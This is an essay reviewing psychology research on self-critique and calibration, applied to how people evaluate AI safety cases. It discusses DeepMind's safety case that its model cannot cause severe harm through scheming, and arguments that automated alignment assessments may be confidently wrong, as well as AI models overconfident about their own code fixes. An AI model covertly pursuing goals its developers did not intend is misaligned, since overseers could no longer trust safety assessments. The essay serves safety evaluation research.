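# Can structured self-critique reduce overconfidence in evaluations of AI safety proposals?

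## Overconfidence, self-critique and safety arguments

Structured self-critique is a fixed procedure in which a judge looks for reasons their conclusion may be wrong before stating how confident they are. Psychologists have tested such procedures since 1980, often with general-knowledge questions, and businesses and intelligence agencies have their own versions. People who judge the safety of AI systems could use them too. They often have to rate arguments as well as test results, and a confident mistake could put a dangerous system into use. It is less clear whether self-critique would make their judgments better or merely more hesitant.

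A safety argument is the reasoning and evidence offered to show that an AI system, or a method of alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), is safe enough. A safety case is a written, structured safety argument for a given system in a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965; the car industry and healthcare have since adopted them. The paper also warns of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms what its authors already believed. Time pressure adds to that danger. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes decision makers who have less and less time for scrutiny and work from partly AI-generated documents, which can look coherent even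 if nobody understands the system.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument is that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, a grasp of what it is and where it is running) to do this, and that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short on at least one of these.

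Suppose a reviewer reads this and puts the chance that the argument holds at 85%. Her instructions then require her to list three ways it could fail. She writes that severe harm may not require much stealth, that the test tasks may poorly represent real work inside Google, and that the developer is improving some of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on. She then lowers her estimate to 60%. Does the 60% deserve more trust than the 85% did?

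Her objections are reasonable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) supports the point about stealth with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 without anyone hiding anything, after a faulty code deployment sent over four million orders to market within 45 minutes. But the reviewer can't tell from a good objection how far to move her estimate, and a single argument can't settle whether she moved it well. If the argument is sound after all, 60% is further from the truth than 85% was. Only a run of judgments with known outcomes can show whether the procedure helps.

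### Scoring confidence

Overconfidence is the mean stated probability of being right minus the share of judgments that are right. In *Known Unknowns* (2015), Walters, Fernbach and colleagues had 134 students answer two-choice trivia questions. On the questions where the students also listed reasons, their confidence averaged 67.4% and they got 62.2% right, so they were overconfident by 5.2 percentage points.

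Calibration is how closely people's stated probabilities match how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person says "70%", they are right 70% of the time. People usually fall short of this. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981) reports that people answering moderately difficult questions are typically right only 75% of the time when they state a probability of 90%.

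A person can be poorly calibrated and still have an average overconfidence of zero. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's instructions illustrate this with two invented quiz-takers, Paul and Baruch, who each answer 72 of 100 questions correctly. Paul is right on half the answers he rates .5, on 70% of those he rates .7, and on all those he rates 1.0. Baruch is right on 60% of his .5 answers and only 80% of his 1.0 answers. Both men's stated probabilities average .72, the same as their proportion of correct answers, so both have an overconfidence of exactly zero. Baruch's overconfidence at the top of the scale cancels his underconfidence at the bottom. A study that reports only average overconfidence would not show the difference between them.

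Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to sound arguments than to flawed ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random sound argument gets a higher rating than a random flawed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a reviewer who rates every sound argument 0.02 and every flawed one 0.01 scores 1.0.

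The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability that an argument is sound and the outcome, which is 1 for a sound argument and 0 for a flawed one. Lower scores are better. An 85% rating gives a squared gap of (1 − 0.85)², or 0.0225, if the argument is sound and 0.85², or 0.7225, if it is flawed.

### Two critiques with the same average effect

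If a reviewer gives each of 100 safety arguments a 0.85 probability of being sound, and 60 of them are sound, her overconfidence is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. Her Brier score is 0.6 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.7225 = 0.3025.

In a hypothetical comparison, a blanket critique lowers every rating to 0.60, while a selective critique lowers the ratings of the sound arguments slightly, to 0.80, and those of the flawed ones much more, to 0.30.

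| | Sound (60) | Flawed (40) | Mean | Overconfidence | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.3025 | 0.5 |
| Blanket critique | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Selective critique | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

Mean confidence is 0.60 and overconfidence is zero after either critique, so measuring overconfidence alone doesn't show which procedure is better. The selective critique lets the reviewer tell a sound argument from a flawed one every time, which she still can't do after the blanket critique.

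The blanket critique lowers confidence by the same amount for sound and flawed arguments, so discrimination does not improve. It does improve the Brier score, by reducing overconfidence. For a reviewer who gives every argument the same rating, the Brier score equals 0.24 (the share of sound arguments times the share of flawed ones) plus the square of her overconfidence. Moving her rating from 0.85 to 0.60 removes 0.25², or 0.0625, which is the most a uniform shift can improve her score. If the critique overshoots and she rates everything 0.35, her score returns to 0.3025, because she is now underconfident by as much as she was overconfident before.

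The reviewer is perfectly calibrated after the blanket critique, since 60% of the arguments she rates 0.60 are sound. After the selective critique, all the arguments she rates 0.80 are sound and all those she rates 0.30 are flawed, so the first rating is too low and the second too high. But few people would prefer the blanket critique, because it can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a company deploys a system only when the rating is at least 0.75. With no critique, it accepts all 100 arguments, including the 40 flawed ones. With the blanket critique, it rejects all 100, including the 60 sound ones. With the selective critique, it makes the right decision on all 100.

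A uniform shift in ratings is also unimpressive because it doesn't require a critique. An analyst who knows the reviewer's record can subtract 0.25 from every rating. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where AI models estimated the probability that proposed software fixes would work. Telling OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to look for bugs first lowered its estimates by 0.11 on fixes that worked and 0.12 on fixes that failed. A simple statistical rescaling of the original estimates gave better calibration than the bug search. Two other models lowered their estimates more on the failing fixes, as a useful critique should, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

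### The procedures

The reason to give reviewers a procedure, rather than just ask them to be careful, is that asking seems to do little. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave some of their 71 participants three pages explaining probability and calibration, with worked examples, and found no effect on confidence or calibration compared with short instructions. All but five of the 71 were overconfident to some degree.

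In consider-the-opposite, people ask how their judgment would look if the evidence or the conclusion pointed the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found in two experiments that this corrected biased judgments more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Reason generation is more concrete, because the judge writes down specific reasons for or against an answer before giving a probability. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) used this method to reduce overconfidence. Walters and colleagues instead had people list unknowns, which are missing information that would help settle the question.

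Other procedures come from working life. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the premortem for business teams, in which members assume at the outset that the project has already failed and explain why. An assigned critic, or devil's advocate, has the job of arguing for the alternative whether or not they believe it. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* (Marchio, 2023) recounts how the US intelligence community tried to make this a standing role in the mid-1970s. An AI critic is a language model that a user asks to find flaws in an answer, a piece of work or an argument, such as the bug-hunting models of Kaddour and colleagues. Using an assigned critic or an AI critic is not strictly self-critique, because the objections come from someone else, but the judge still has to decide what those objections are worth, so the same scores apply.

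The popularity of these techniques is a poor guide to which of them work. The research organisation RAND found that US intelligence agencies strongly promoted structured techniques for analysts but made little effort to assess whether the techniques improved the analysis.

### Why overconfidence matters in AI safety

The most direct argument that AI safety has a special problem with overconfidence comes from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They examine a plan, proposed by several researchers, to let AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and to use the results to decide whether the next, more capable generation of agents is safe. Such a programme would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming and could take the form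 of a safety case. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be compelling and catastrophically wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues start from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They think alignment research is full of such tasks because nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model, and then judge how much these reveal about what they care about. As evidence that experts can collectively get such judgments wrong, Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after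 the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

A systematic flaw of this kind is hard to find through self-critique, because reviewers draw their objections from the same understanding that produced their first rating. Walters and colleagues distinguish between overlooking something one knows and never having known it. An analyst who knows that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but has forgotten to ask whether a country has any, may well think of it when told to list unknowns, while an analyst who never knew about the uranium won't. Similarly, a physicist in 1880 could have listed many doubts about the aether's properties without doubting that it existed.

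Reviewers can also become overconfident by treating related evidence as independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rest on the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose, as an invented example, that each paper alone doubles the odds that the model is not scheming. A reviewer who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent arrives at odds of 1,024 to 1. If the ten papers are really one piece of evidence repeated, the odds are 2 to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming is one in three instead of about one in a thousand. Most real bodies of evidence would lie somewhere between these extremes. The total can be badly wrong even if no individual paper contains a mistake, and a reviewer who criticises the papers one at a time may never question the theory they share.

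Bowkis and colleagues expect both problems to get worse as AI does more of the work. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors. And if developers train agents to win the approval of human judges, the errors that remain will be the ones those judges don't notice.

In most fields, experience eventually exposes overconfidence. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters among people with little or no overconfidence, and all of them get regular feedback on their judgments. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. A safety reviewer who is too optimistic about an AI system may find out only after its release, when the harm could be irreversible, so she has few safe chances to learn that she is overconfident.

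Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument for overconfidence, but they did not measure how many real safety assessments were too confident. The aether example shows that a whole field can be wrong, but not how often alignment researchers are. Carlsmith (2025) gives grounds for a milder view in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, pointing out that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a pretty good record of evaluating. That seems right for a single experiment with a clear result. It is less reassuring about combining many such experiments into one number for a whole system, which is the step where the problem in the ten-paper example arises. Bowkis and colleagues also think structured deliberation and adversarial review are likely to be insufficient, because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They offer no experiment on that point either,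 and a procedure could still help even if it is insufficient.

Excessive doubt also does harm, even where the stakes are this high. A reviewer who marks everything down will hold back useful systems, and may also reject a sound alignment method and leave a worse one in place. Walters and colleagues raise the same worry about debiasing in general, because a blanket reduction in confidence makes well-calibrated people underconfident and underconfident people even more so.

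High stakes justify caution, but it should be applied in the threshold for action. Suppose accepting a flawed argument does nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The break-even probability that the argument is sound is then 0.90, because a 10% chance of nine units of harm equals a 90% chance of one. A reviewer who believes the probability is 0.85 should report 0.85, and the decision maker should reject the argument. If the reviewer lowers her estimate to be safe and the decision maker also sets a high threshold, they count the same caution twice, and neither knows how much extra caution this adds.

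To find out whether a critique is selective or blanket, researchers need judgments they can mark right or wrong. This is hard with safety arguments because often nobody knows which ones are correct. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on substitutes, such as problems that an expert can grade and a non-expert can't. Trivia questions are a simpler substitute with known answers, and most of what researchers know about listing reasons against one's own view began with them.

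## Laboratory experiments on listing reasons against one's own answer

People may be overconfident about a trivia answer because they sense correctly how sure they ought to be but put too high a number on it, or because they weighed the evidence badly. The first problem would need only a fixed correction to the numbers. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that bad weighing was at least part of the trouble. They thought that people lean towards one answer early on and then look mostly for evidence that supports it. If so, making people write down reasons against their answer should improve their judgment.

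### Reasons for and against both answers

For their first experiment, Koriat and colleagues recruited 73 paid volunteers through the University of Oregon student newspaper. The volunteers first answered ten two-choice questions in the usual format, picking an answer and giving a probability between .5 and 1.0 that it was right. One question in the pool was whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome.

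They then answered ten more questions, each on its own page with a four-cell table for listing reasons for and against each answer. They had to write down every reason they could think of, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rate its strength from 1 to 7. They chose an answer and stated a probability only after completing the table. Each question took about three minutes. Five people skipped some probabilities or misused the scale, which left 68 to analyse.

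Overconfidence fell from .091 on the ordinary questions to .028 on the questions with reasons. Mean confidence fell slightly, from .720 to .697, while the share of right answers rose more, from .629 to .669. Nearly two thirds of the fall in overconfidence therefore came from people being right more often. The rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, so some or all of it may have been due to chance.

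The Brier score improved from .246 to .209. Koriat and colleagues split this score into three parts:

Brier score = knowledge + calibration − resolution

The knowledge part is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, which on the ordinary questions was .629 × .371, or .233. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of answers that were right at that probability. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies from one confidence level to another. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it.

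Resolution, the closest this experiment has to a measure of discrimination, doubled from .009 to .018. If people sorted their answers into two equal piles, "doubtful" and "confident", a resolution of .009 would mean that 53% of the doubtful answers and 72% of the confident ones were right. At .018, the figures would be 53% and 80%. That would be a useful gain for a safety reviewer, but this change was not statistically significant either. Of the three parts, only calibration improved significantly, from .022 to .005. Koriat and colleagues called the result one of the best calibrations they had observed.

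### One reason at a time

Filling in a four-cell table is a lot of work, and it mixes helpful reasons with useless ones. In a second experiment, Koriat and colleagues had 200 new volunteers answer 30 questions normally and then 30 more with a shorter task. This time people chose an answer first, and then one group wrote the best reason supporting it, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Everyone gave a probability at the end.

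Writing supporting reasons made no difference. Overconfidence was .098 without them and .094 with them. Koriat and colleagues took this to mean that people think of supporting reasons anyway. The result also counts against the idea that extra effort of any kind would help. The group that wrote a reason against their choice had a significantly better calibration score, which went from .015 to .009. Their overconfidence fell from .074 to .052, but not significantly. Writing one reason of each kind had no significant effect.

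The experiment also helped address a weakness of the first one, in which everybody answered the ordinary questions first and might have improved with practice. Calibration did not steadily improve over the first 30 questions or the last 30, so practice is an unlikely explanation.

The groups in this experiment differed less than it might seem from how psychologists often cite it, which is as evidence that writing reasons against an answer is what improves calibration. The calibration score went from .012 to .006 in the group that wrote both kinds of reason. The group that wrote only a reason against also improved by .006, although only one of the two improvements was significant. Mean confidence fell by .009 in both groups and by .006 in the group that wrote supporting reasons.

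Koriat and colleagues were puzzled that asking for reasons both for and against an answer did not help. They noticed that the reasons against often just qualified the supporting reason. They also had 44 more people give their reasons before choosing an answer, and found no improvement. A supporting reason may spoil the effect of a contrary one, or the effect of a single reason may be too small to measure reliably in groups of this size.

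People also found the task hard. Of the 66 who had to write reasons against their choice, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of it. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included. If a review form had a box for objections, some reviewers would probably use it to defend their judgement instead. Requiring more objections may not help, because struggling to find many can make people more confident.

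### What people did with their reasons

Koriat and colleagues also compared people's confidence in each answer in the first experiment with how strong they had rated their reasons. Confidence had a correlation of .66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but .00 with that of the first reason for the rejected answer and −.02 with that of the first reason against the chosen one. This is awkward for the idea of self-critique, because people had written down and rated the contrary evidence but seem to have ignored it when deciding how sure to be about that particular question.

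Koriat and colleagues suggested how contrary reasons could improve calibration even if their strength made no difference. Having to produce such reasons may lower a person's confidence in general, while supporting evidence still determines which answers get the higher confidence ratings. This is close to a uniform shift. A reviewer who worked this way might write a strong objection to one safety argument and a weak one to another, then mark both arguments down by about the same amount.

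A uniform shift in confidence wouldn't improve resolution, so the improvement is evidence against one, but it could be due to chance. Koriat and colleagues also warned that their question format may have encouraged people to neglect contrary reasons. They asked for the probability that the chosen answer was right, and people might rely more on those reasons if asked for the probability that it was wrong.

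Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, note that studies from 1982 and 1992 had trouble replicating the original result, and that there is little other direct evidence that a biased search causes overconfidence. They propose a slightly different cause, which is that people quickly notice which option feels more familiar, build an explanation of why it is true, and never properly consider the other option. If people tried to explain why the other option might be true, that explanation would often sound fairly good too.

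To test this, Sieck and colleagues gave 184 Ohio State University students a quiz on personal finance. One question asked which type of car insurance covers damage to your own car in an accident you caused. The right answer, collision insurance, appeared next to a tempting wrong answer for some students (liability, which 35% of high-school seniors had chosen in an earlier survey) and a less tempting one for others (comprehensive, which 10.5% had chosen).

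Some of the students judged the two options together, as in most such experiments. Others judged each option as if they had seen only that one, and gave a probability from 0 to 100% that it was true. These two probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so Sieck and colleagues rescaled them. For example, a student who gave 80% to collision and 40% to liability would count as 80/120, or 67%, confident in collision.

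Judging the options separately reduced confidence and overconfidence, with no significant change in accuracy. It also made confidence more sensitive to the quality of the wrong answer. Among students who explicitly chose an answer, those who judged the options together were only 0.15 standard deviations more confident when the wrong answer was weak than when it was strong, compared with 0.67 for those who judged them separately. Accuracy differed between the two kinds of question by about 0.67 standard deviations in both groups, so the students who judged separately lowered their confidence on the questions they were more likely to get wrong.

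This is better evidence of a selective effect than anything in the 1980 experiments, and students didn't have to write any reasons. A safety reviewer could try something similar by rating "this argument holds" and "this argument fails" on separate occasions. This might not work, because "this argument fails" covers many possibilities and is much vaguer than "liability insurance".

### Considering the opposite

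Much of the everyday bias that worries psychologists concerns questions that, unlike trivia, have disputed answers. Lord and colleagues studied two such biases. In biased assimilation, people accept new evidence on a social issue when it supports their side and find fault with it when it doesn't. In biased hypothesis testing, which they studied in judgments of personality, a person who suspects that a stranger is an extrovert tends to ask questions that invite extroverted answers.

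Lord and colleagues got people to consider the opposite in two ways. They told some to do it, and for others they changed the materials so that the opposite possibility stood out. Telling people to be fair and unbiased worked less well. This comparison matters because people in experiments often try to do what they think the experimenter wants. An instruction to be unbiased makes the experimenter's wishes more obvious, so if people had only been trying to please, it should have worked at least as well.

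These experiments are of limited use for studying overconfidence because their questions had no right answers. They can show that people treat the two sides more evenly, but not that their conclusions are closer to the truth. There also doesn't appear to be a preregistered replication, meaning a repeat in which researchers commit to their analysis before collecting data. The general approach has some support outside the student laboratory. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less swayed by a suggested value after listing arguments against it.

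Considering the opposite could reduce overconfidence simply because explaining an outcome can make it seem more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a long line of experiments on this effect, which psychologists call the explanation bias. In one of the earliest, from 1977, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why an event, such as suicide, might have happened later in the patient's life. They knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely. Explaining how a safety argument could fail may therefore make failure seem more likely, whether or not the argument is good.

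Hirt and Markman asked what happens when people explain a second outcome. People might split the difference between the two outcomes, become confused and mark the middle of the scale, or realise that the future is less predictable than they thought and begin to imagine other outcomes as well.

These are hard to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes, so Hirt and Markman used events with more. In one example, a pupil moves from special education to an ordinary classroom, and the pupil's marks may go up, stay the same or go down. Some people explain why the marks might go up and then why they might not change. Others explain why they might go down and then why they might not change. If people split the difference, the first group should be more optimistic than the second. If they are confused, both groups should end up in the middle with little confidence in their forecasts. If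 they imagine other outcomes as well, both groups should confidently forecast whichever outcome is easiest to imagine.

The results favoured the third possibility. Explaining a second outcome reduced bias in people's judgments even when that outcome wasn't the opposite of the first, and people had spontaneously considered further outcomes. This is the most encouraging account of how self-critique might work, since one objection can prompt a wider search. However, the effect depended on how plausible people found the alternative.

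Plausibility may explain why some forms of self-critique have no effect. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, describe the earlier research as mixed. As evidence that self-critique can help, they cite Hoch (1985), who also found that reasons against a favoured prediction affected confidence more than reasons for it. In their first experiment, 78 students each wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for completing a school assignment, then predicted when they would actually finish.

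The worst-case scenarios contained nearly six problems per student, compared with about half a problem in the realistic ones. Even so, the worst-case scenarios made no significant difference to students' predictions. On average across all three groups, students expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline and finished almost exactly on it. None expected to be late, but 20% were. Students rated the plausibility of their worst-case scenarios at 4.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.6 for the realistic ones, so they may have felt entitled to ignore the worst cases.

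In a later experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people did consider pessimistic scenarios when predicting how long someone else would take. This suggests that a reviewer with no stake in a safety argument would benefit more from the exercise than the people who wrote it, though an assignment deadline is much more personal than most technical arguments.

### Listing unknowns

A reason against an answer is evidence for some other answer, whereas an unknown could favour either side. Walters and colleagues therefore expected that noticing unknowns would move people's confidence towards the level of pure guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. They compared considering unknowns with considering the alternative, a version of the 1980 task in which people list reasons why an option they rejected might be right.

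In their Study 2, 254 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered eight questions with four options each. One group only answered and gave their confidence. A second group also wrote two reasons supporting one of the options they had rejected. A third listed two unknowns. The instructions used the example of a question about which of four cars has the largest engine, where an unknown might be "I don't know what a CX-5 is".

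Overconfidence was 23.5% in the group with no extra task and 15.5% in the group that listed unknowns, a significant difference. It was 17.2% in the group that considered the alternative, and the difference from the group with no extra task fell just short of significance (p = .07). The two techniques did not differ significantly.

The analysis in Study 3 included 250 people from an online panel. Each answered ten two-choice questions normally and then ten more using one of the techniques. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5% to 0.8%. Considering the alternative reduced it from 4.5% to 3.4%, which was not a significant change. Listing unknowns clearly lowered confidence more, but the difference between the two reductions in overconfidence was not significant (p = .16). Walters and colleagues nonetheless present listing unknowns as the more effective technique.

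Overconfidence can fall because people become less confident or because they get more answers right. The two right-hand columns of the table below show where each reduction came from. The first four rows are from Koriat and colleagues and the last four are from Walters and colleagues. All figures are in percentage points, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Task | Overconfidence without it | Overconfidence with it | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
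|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 | 2.8 | −2.3 | +4.0 |
| One supporting reason | 9.8 | 9.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| One reason against | 7.4 | 5.2 | −0.9 | +1.5 |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 | 5.7 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Reasons for a rejected option (Study 2) | 23.5 | 17.2 | +0.3 | +6.6 |
| Unknowns (Study 2) | 23.5 | 15.5 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Reasons for a rejected option (Study 3) | 4.5 | 3.4 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
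| Unknowns (Study 3) | 5.5 | 0.8 | −5.0 | −0.3 |

None of the tasks that asked for contrary reasons lowered average confidence by more than 2.3 points. When these tasks helped noticeably, it was mostly because people switched to the right answer. The only significant rise in accuracy was 6.6 points in Study 2, and it did not recur in Study 3. Listing unknowns lowered confidence by four or five points both times, without a significant change in accuracy. A reviewer who went from 85% to 60% after writing three objections would be making a far bigger adjustment than the average participant in any of these experiments.

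Walters and colleagues overstate the accuracy gain in the 1980 experiment. They write that considering the alternative raised accuracy from 62.9% to 69.7%, but 69.7% was the participants' mean confidence. The participants' accuracy was 66.9%, so the gain was 4 points instead of nearly 7.

### Do unknowns lower confidence selectively?

Walters and colleagues claim that listing unknowns lowers confidence only where it is too high. The questions in Study 3 covered nine topics, and people were overconfident on some but not on others. The researchers split the sample and used separate data to identify the topics where people were overconfident and to measure the effect. If they had just picked out the topics with the worst overconfidence and measured those again, they would have seen an improvement even with a useless technique, because some of the extreme scores would have been due to chance.

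People were overconfident on four topics: the calories in foods, the calories in drinks, atomic weights and which of two US presidents was elected first. Overconfidence on these topics fell from 15.3% to 6.8% when people listed unknowns. On the other five, which included state populations and films' box-office revenue, people were already slightly underconfident, and listing unknowns moved them only from −2.6% to −3.9%. Considering the alternative had no significant effect on either group of topics.

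A useful critique should produce this pattern, but the evidence for it is not strong. The reduction was 7.2 points larger in the overconfident subjects, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 14.8 (p = .063), so the data are still just compatible with no difference. The test also used overconfidence, not confidence alone, so changes in accuracy could have contributed to the difference.

It is also easier to identify subjects that deserve less confidence than to identify individual answers that do. Somebody who lists unknowns may realise that they know very little about atomic weights and lower their confidence in all their answers on that subject. That improves calibration, but it doesn't tell them which of those answers are wrong. Similarly, a safety reviewer might learn to be less sure about, for example, arguments that depend on reading a model's internal signals, but still be unable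 to tell which of those arguments are flawed.

One result in Study 1 tentatively suggests that noticing unknowns could even make people's confidence a worse guide to which of their answers are right. On the three questions where people listed reasons, they also rated how far each reason concerned something known or unknown, on a scale from 1 to 7. When Walters and colleagues compared the same person's answers to different questions, each extra point towards "unknown" was associated with a fall of 3.7 points in confidence but a rise of 3.3 points in accuracy. People were therefore less confident about the answers they were more likely to get right, which is the opposite of good discrimination. Walters and colleagues had not predicted this, and with only three questions, it may just mean that one of them was easy to guess but hard to feel sure about.

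Study 1 also included a small test of open-ended reason generation. People listed everything that made them more or less confident on those three questions, but did not do this for the other seven. Their overconfidence did not differ significantly between the two sets. The comparison was not controlled, because the sets contained different questions, but it is little evidence that writing down reasons of any kind is enough to reduce overconfidence.

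### Trick questions and random error

All these experiments assume that the overconfidence was real. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue that much of the apparent overconfidence came from how researchers chose questions and analysed the answers.

Rome is slightly farther north than New York, but many people would guess the opposite because New York has colder winters. Their guess is reasonable, since colder cities usually lie farther north, and this rule would give the right answer for most pairs of cities. But quiz writers like surprising facts, and a quiz with too many questions of this kind will make sensible people look overconfident.

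Juslin and colleagues tested this idea by collecting results from earlier studies with two-choice questions. In 95 sets of results, researchers had selected the questions informally or hadn't said how they selected them. In another 35, they had drawn items at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both cases, but people got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones. They were therefore overconfident by 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the random ones.

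Selected questions produced more overconfidence than random ones even when the two sets were equally difficult. Juslin and colleagues matched the sets because people are usually more overconfident on hard questions, and the selected questions might simply have been harder. In sets where people got 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points with selected questions and 5 points with random ones, so selection didn't account for all of it.

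Random error could explain some of the rest. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994 that people can look overconfident even if their private sense of certainty is perfectly accurate, because of random error in the numbers they report. The limits of the scale also skew these errors. On a scale that starts at 50%, someone who is guessing can slip upwards to 60% but not downwards to 40%. On a hard quiz, where people guess a lot, these slips raise average confidence above accuracy. On an easy quiz the opposite happens, because someone who is certain can only slip downwards.

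Juslin and colleagues used the noise in their own laboratory's data to estimate that this effect alone would produce about 6 points of overconfidence on a quiz where people get half the answers right, and 6 points of underconfidence on one where they get every answer right. By the same estimate, it would produce about 3 points of overconfidence on a quiz where people get 63% right, a third of what Koriat and colleagues measured on their ordinary questions.

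Neither objection explains the differences between conditions. Koriat and colleagues spread six sets of questions of matching difficulty over the conditions, so any trick questions would have affected both. But the objections do change how to interpret the improvement. People who lower their confidence on a tricky quiz will score better on that quiz, but if they keep the habit, they may become underconfident about ordinary questions. The 1980 quiz did contain some tricky questions. In an earlier study, people had got the hardest of them right only 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

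In Study 3, Walters and colleagues had a computer draw five questions at random in each subject from a bank of 778,169, so nobody could favour surprising facts. People were still overconfident by about 5 points before using either technique, much as Juslin and colleagues had found for random questions of similar difficulty. Listing unknowns removed nearly all of this overconfidence and did little harm in the subjects where people were not overconfident.

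Random sampling does not remove random error, which could account for more than half of those 5 points. The sampling was also only within topics, and someone still had to choose the topics. With more questions on atomic weights and fewer on state populations, the same people would have looked much more overconfident. Sieck and colleagues deal better with random error, arguing that theories based on it give no reason to expect less overconfidence when people judge options one at a time, unless one also assumes that the amount of error changes.

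The same problem would affect any experiment in which reviewers look for flaws that researchers have planted in safety arguments. If the researchers favour subtle and surprising flaws, reviewers with good instincts will look overconfident, and a critique that makes them doubt everything will seem to work. Trivia researchers can avoid this by drawing at random from a list of all countries or all foods, but no such list exists for safety arguments.

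## Too many objections, premortems and devil's advocates

Koriat and colleagues found that many people struggled to write even one reason against their own answer. An organisation that wants thorough reviews might still ask reviewers for ten. The best-known warning against this is *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002), which reported that people became more convinced of a conclusion after trying to list many thoughts against it. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it now looks weaker than it did in 2002.

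### Asking for ten objections

Sanna and colleagues studied hindsight bias, the tendency of people to believe, after learning an outcome, that they would have predicted it. In their first experiment, 56 undergraduates read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some did not learn who won and estimated one side's chances. The others read either that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had, listed two or ten thoughts about how the losing side could have won, and then estimated the probability of that alternative.

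A second experiment, with 79 students, added a group who knew the outcome but listed nothing. This time, students who knew the outcome said what chance they would have given the winner if they hadn't been told the result. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the reported winner. For students who didn't know the outcome, it shows the average probability they gave to the side used for comparison.

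| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome unknown | 45% | 48% |
| Outcome known, no thoughts listed | – | 58% |
| Outcome known, two thoughts requested | 55% | 54% |
| Outcome known, ten thoughts requested | 76% | 68% |

In the second experiment, knowing the outcome raised the estimate by 10 points, and having to list ten thoughts doubled this bias to 20 points. Sanna and colleagues attributed the increase to how hard the task felt. Students rated listing ten thoughts at 6 out of 7 for difficulty, compared with 3 for listing two, and most could not reach ten. The students seem to have reasoned that if it was so hard to think of ways the Gurkhas could have won, there couldn't be many. Asking for two thoughts avoided this increase but did not clearly reduce the bias, since the 54% in that group was not significantly different from the 58% or the 48%.

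Sanna and Schwarz (2004) later extended the idea to predictions, proposing that thinking of 12 ways to fail is equivalent to thinking of 3 ways to succeed. If so, a review form that requires a long list of objections would work like a short list of reasons to approve the system. The 2002 experiments didn't test this. The students already knew the outcome and had to set it aside, whereas a safety reviewer doesn't know it. The experiments also didn't measure whether the students' confidence matched their accuracy.

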